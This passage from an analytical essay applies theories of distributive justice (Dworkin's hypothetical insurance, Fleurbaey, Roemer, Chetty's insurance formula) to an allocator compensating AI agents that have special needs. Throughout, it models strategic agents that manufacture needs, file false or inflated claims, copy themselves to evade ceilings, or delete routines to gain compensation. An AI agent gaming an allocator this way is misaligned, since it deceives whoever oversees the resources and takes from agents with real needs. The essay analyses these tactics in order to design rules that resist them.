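Without the requirement it would have 100, so it gains by adopting the requirement only if a is more than two thirds. Other agents' requirements do not change this threshold, because they reduce both amounts equally. If the allocator covers 60%, no agent gains by adopting the requirement, which avoids the prisoner's dilemma that would have left all ten agents with the equivalent of 70 units.

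Agent 1 bears most of the burden of this deterrence. It keeps 77 units for its work and each of the others keeps 97, the same as when the allocator gives measured need a weight of 0.6. With full cover, each agent keeps 95.

The threshold also depends on things the allocator may not know. For a need that costs k units and brings a private benefit of v in a group of n agents, adoption stops being worthwhile when

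a < (1 − v/k) × n / (n − 1)

If the private benefit is 40 units instead of 20, the allocator can cover at most 22% of the cost without encouraging adoption. Larger groups need slightly lower caps. With a benefit of 20 units, the cap falls from 67% for ten agents to 60% for 1,000.

Partial cover deters agents that have to pay the remaining cost, but an agent with a false need has no cost to pay. If it can choose the size of its claim, it will ask for 83 units to receive 50. Agent 1 could do the same only by lying. An owner who sells its agent an image service can likewise raise the price, so partial cover does little against inflated invoices.

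### Ceilings and cut-off dates

The allocator can set a ceiling on the compensation each agent receives or on total compensation. If claims exceed the ceiling on the total, claimants share the money in proportion to their claims. The table shows what each agent has left for its work under variants of the cost-covering rule when agent 1 genuinely needs 50 units and agent 2 falsely claims 200.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Each other agent |
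|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Full cover | 75 | 275 | 75 |
| 60% cover | 65 | 205 | 85 |
| Ceiling of 50 units per agent | 90 | 140 | 90 |
| Ceiling of 100 units on the total | 60 | 170 | 90 |
| Ceiling of 50 units per agent, but agent 2 has three copies | 75 | 275 | 75 |

The per-agent ceiling works best here because it happens to match agent 1's need. If agent 1 needed 120 units, it would receive only 50 and have 25 left for its work, even if no other agent claimed anything.

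Copying defeats this ceiling. Suppose agent 2 makes three copies of itself, and the allocator makes all four share one basic allotment but compensates each for its own needs. Four false claims of 50 units bring in as much as one uncapped claim of 200. The allocator could apply the ceiling to an agent and its copies together, but then four copies of agent 1 that each worked for a different blind user would have to share a single speech allowance.

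The ceiling on the total guarantees that agents without special needs keep at least 90 units, however many claims the others make. But false claims reduce the compensation that genuine claimants receive. Agent 2 gets 80 of the 100 units in the table because it claimed four times as much as agent 1. If all nine other agents falsely claimed 50 units each, every claimant would get 10 units, and agent 1 would have 50 left for its work, the same as without compensation.

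A cut-off date protects the pool from new needs. The allocator compensates agents for needs they created for themselves before the date, but not after it. If it announces the date in advance, agents will rush to create needs before then, so the date has to be in the past, preferably before anyone expected compensation. The allocator can then compensate agents such as agent 10, which deleted its routine before the rule existed, without rewarding manufactured need.

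A cut-off date for compensating new needs makes old needs valuable. An agent that has one will hesitate to get rid of it, and may make copies that inherit it. The cut-off must also apply only to self-made needs, because otherwise an agent whose memory chip failed after the date would get nothing. The allocator must therefore know both when a need arose and who caused it, which requires the investigation that a cap was supposed to avoid.

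### The insurance that agents would have bought

All of these caps leave open how generous the allocator should be. Dworkin's hypothetical insurance offers a principled answer. Clayton explains that it gives disadvantaged people the average payout that people would have insured for if they had been well informed, with equal resources and no knowledge of their own risk. According to Pomona College lecture notes, a state could do this by collecting the premium for the average policy through taxes and paying the benefit to everyone with the condition it covers.

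*Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc*, a 2009 post on Crooked Timber, applies the idea to health care. On Dworkin's view, a just society provides the treatments its members would insure themselves for if they knew what every procedure costs and achieves but not how likely they were to fall ill. If nobody would pay the premiums for a very expensive treatment with little benefit, the society need not provide it.

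The ten agents show how this produces a cap. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of developing a need that it must meet in full before it can do any work, and that its outcome is the square root of the units it then has left. Before they know which of them will have the need, the agents can either buy full cover at cost or go without:

- If they buy cover for a need of k units, every agent ends up with 100 − k/10 units for its work.
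- If they go without, and the need is too large for an agent to meet from its own 100 units, an agent has a 90% chance of an outcome of 10 and a 10% chance of 0. The average is 9.

An outcome of 9 requires 81 units, so the agents would buy cover for needs of up to 190 units. They would insure fully against agent 1's 50-unit need, which gives everyone 95 units, as under the cost-covering rule. They would not insure against a need of 900 units, because the premium would leave each of them only 10 units. If half of the agents were expected to have the need, premiums would be higher and the limit would fall to 150 units.

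Williams thinks this is a better answer to the problem of cost than Rawls's, because people's preferences and the prices of different goods determine where compensation stops. But the cap can leave disadvantaged people much worse off than others. According to Pomona College notes, nobody would pay the premiums for a policy so generous that its holders would no longer envy people without handicaps, so the result fails Dworkin's own envy test. Clayton notes that Dworkin at first seemed to treat the insurance payout as the minimum that justice requires, and later as all that it requires.

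Dworkin replied to Otsuka that people should be equally placed with respect to risk, not once they know how things have turned out. Otsuka disagrees, and imagines a horrible illness whose only treatment is expensive and barely effective, until researchers discover a miracle cure that cheap insurance covers. Otsuka thinks the cure brings society closer to equality, whereas Dworkin thinks society was already equal if everyone had had the same chance to insure. Williams suggests they are talking about different things, because one can regret a misfortune as unjust in some sense without thinking that anyone has acted unjustly by not removing it. On Otsuka's view, an agent with an uninsurable need would still have a complaint about equality, even if a cap were the best policy available.

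### When insurance favours the efficient

Hypothetical insurance works less well for agents that use more units at every step, because it can favour efficient agents, as in Roemer and Trannoy's two-person example. Under the square-root assumption, if each of the ten agents had a one-in-ten chance of an efficiency of 2/3, they would choose the utilitarian division, which would give agent 1 only about 69 units.

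Roemer has extended this objection from Dworkin's scheme to other thought experiments in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. He concludes that one such argument, when made precise, recommends transfers from disabled to able people. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer similarly find that formal versions of Dworkin's proposal and of one by the economist John Harsanyi often favour the better off.

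How far the objection applies depends on how risk-averse the agents are. If doubling an agent's outcome is always worth the same to it, the agents choose an equal split, and agent 1 gets 100 units. If they are twice as risk-averse by the standard measure, agent 1 gets about 120. Its share approaches the 143 units of the equal-outcome rule only as their risk aversion grows without limit.

*Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey 2007) explains why insurance can work well for losses of replaceable property but badly for damage to people's ability to benefit from resources. When bad luck destroys only replaceable property, as in a fire or theft, people insure so that they end up equally well off whatever happens. When it damages their ability to benefit from resources, they may want more resources in the situations where they can use them best. The fixed overhead of Agent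 1's speech model is like a loss of property, while low efficiency is like damage to that ability. Hypothetical insurance therefore compensates fully for a moderate fixed overhead but may pay nothing for inefficiency, or even penalise it.

Fleurbaey also rejects Dworkin's focus on what people would have decided in ignorance. An observer who knew how everyone's luck would turn out would see that some people were bargaining away their own interests. Even an ordinary observer often knows how many people will be unlucky, though not which ones, and can therefore already judge whether the final distribution is fair. Fleurbaey sees no reason to treat a hypothetical decision as binding on agents who never made it.

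Dworkin's scheme contains another safeguard. According to Brown (2011), it bases payouts for lack of talent on what people could earn rather than what they do earn, which restricts the less talented in their choice of occupation. An allocator could similarly compensate agent 2 based on what it could achieve with the tools available to it, so that disconnecting its store of saved results would gain it nothing. But an agent could still gain by permanently deleting a routine, because it could then achieve less, and an honest agent might have to take whatever work it does most efficiently.

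### How much to pay when need responds to payment

Hypothetical insurance treats the chance of having a need as given. In 1978, the economist Martin Baily derived a condition for the best level of unemployment benefit when benefits affect how long people stay out of work. Chetty (2006) showed in *A general formula for the optimal level of social insurance* that a similar condition holds much more widely, and noted that, with a change of notation, it also applies to risks such as injury and disability.

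The condition compares the value of a little more money for people in need with its value for everyone else. Let u′(need) be the extra utility that someone in need gets from one more unit, and u′(others) the extra utility that anyone else gets from it. Let ε be the percentage by which time spent in need rises when the benefit rises by 1%. In the simplest version, the best benefit satisfies

(u′(need) − u′(others)) / u′(others) = ε

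Each extra unit paid to those in need takes more than one unit from the others, because the higher benefit also increases need. The insurer should therefore stop raising the benefit while a unit is still worth more to those in need than to the others. In the general version, both values are averages over time and circumstances, and the right-hand side is ε / (1 − D), where D is the proportion of time people spend in need. The formula divides by 1 − D because someone who is in need for longer also contributes for less time.

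This condition is exact, whereas Baily used an approximation based on how far people's consumption drops when they lose their jobs. Chetty finds that the approximation sometimes puts the best benefit level more than 30% too low, and offers a correction that brings the error below 4% in his examples.

Suppose one of the ten agents has a 50-unit need, so that D is 0.1, and that doubling the units an agent has for its work is always worth the same to it. The condition then gives these levels of cover:

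| Response of need to a 1% rise in the payment (ε) | Best share of the cost to cover | Units left for work, agent 1 | Units left for work, each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 86 | 96 |
| 0.25% | 58% | 76 | 97 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 63 | 99 |
| 0.9% or more at every level | 0% | 50 | 100 |

The more strongly need responds to payment, the less the insurer should cover. Part of a person's disability usually stays the same whatever the benefit is. The needs of self-modifying agents may respond far more, and the best level of cover could then be zero, even though agent 1's need is real.

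The condition describes gradual responses, but agents built alike may all respond at once. If every agent can adopt the requirement with the private benefit of 20, none of them adopts it at 66% cover and all of them do at 67%. The best policy is then to keep cover just below the threshold. The condition cannot be used to find that policy because Chetty assumes that small changes in benefits have smooth effects.

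His insurer also aims only to maximise people's expected utility. The operator of a shared data centre might care more about total work done or profit. An egalitarian might reject the aim too, because the condition equalises the value of an extra unit rather than how well off people are. If need does not respond to compensation at all, the condition fully covers a fixed overhead, but when the need comes from low efficiency, it can again favour the efficient.

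False claims are a further reason to pay less. An unemployed person in the model really has no wage, whereas an agent with a false need has plenty of units and gains little from one more. If the insurer cannot tell agents with false needs from those with real ones, an extra unit paid to claimants is worth less on average.

### Who pays for a cap

The main objection to caps is that they reduce compensation for innocent claimants because strategic ones might manufacture needs. When cover falls from 100% to 60%, Agent 1 loses 18 units, while each of the other nine gains only 2. If none of the nine would ever have manufactured a need, the cap has hurt the one agent the rule was meant to help without preventing any abuse.

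However, agent 1 may be better off with the cap if the others would adopt the requirement without it. Each adoption under full cover takes 5 units from agent 1. If four others adopt the requirement, agent 1 has 75 units left for its work, less than the 77 it would have with 60% cover and no adoptions. If all nine others do, it has only 50. An honest agent with a genuine need could therefore reasonably vote for partial cover if it expected at least four others to exploit full cover.

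Partial cover can discourage agents from creating real needs, but it does not stop them from claiming false ones. If all nine others falsely claim 50 units, agent 1 has 50 units left for its work with either full or 60% cover. If they raise their claims to 83 units to make up for the 60% rate, agent 1 has only 32 left. Partial cover is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a need exists.

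Good records of where needs came from would allow the allocator to cap only self-made needs and cover the rest in full. The records would not have to be very reliable. Suppose the allocator gives nothing for needs it recognises as self-made. An agent considering the 50-unit requirement would then gain from adopting it only if the allocator failed to recognise the need as self-made more than two thirds of the time. Records that identified just over one in three self-made needs would therefore be enough to deter it. If the agent's private benefit were 40 units, though, the records would have to identify almost four in five.

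Mistakes in the other direction are more serious. If the allocator wrongly concluded that agent 1 had created its own need, agent 1 would get nothing extra and have 50 units left for its work. The allocator could limit the harm by still covering half of any need that appears self-made. Agent 1 would then have about 72 units after such a mistake, and 95 if the allocator classified its need correctly. Under a 60% cap on every need it would have 77 either way, so it would do better with the cap only on needs that appear self-made, unless mistakes were very common. However, the allocator would then have to detect two in three self-made needs from the records to keep the requirement unattractive.

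Agents without a history are the hardest to classify. If the allocator treats their needs as innocent, owners can collect full compensation by building new agents with expensive requirements. If it treats their needs as self-made, an agent that has just started working for a blind user will get only half the cost of its speech model, although neither the agent nor the user has done anything to deserve the cut.
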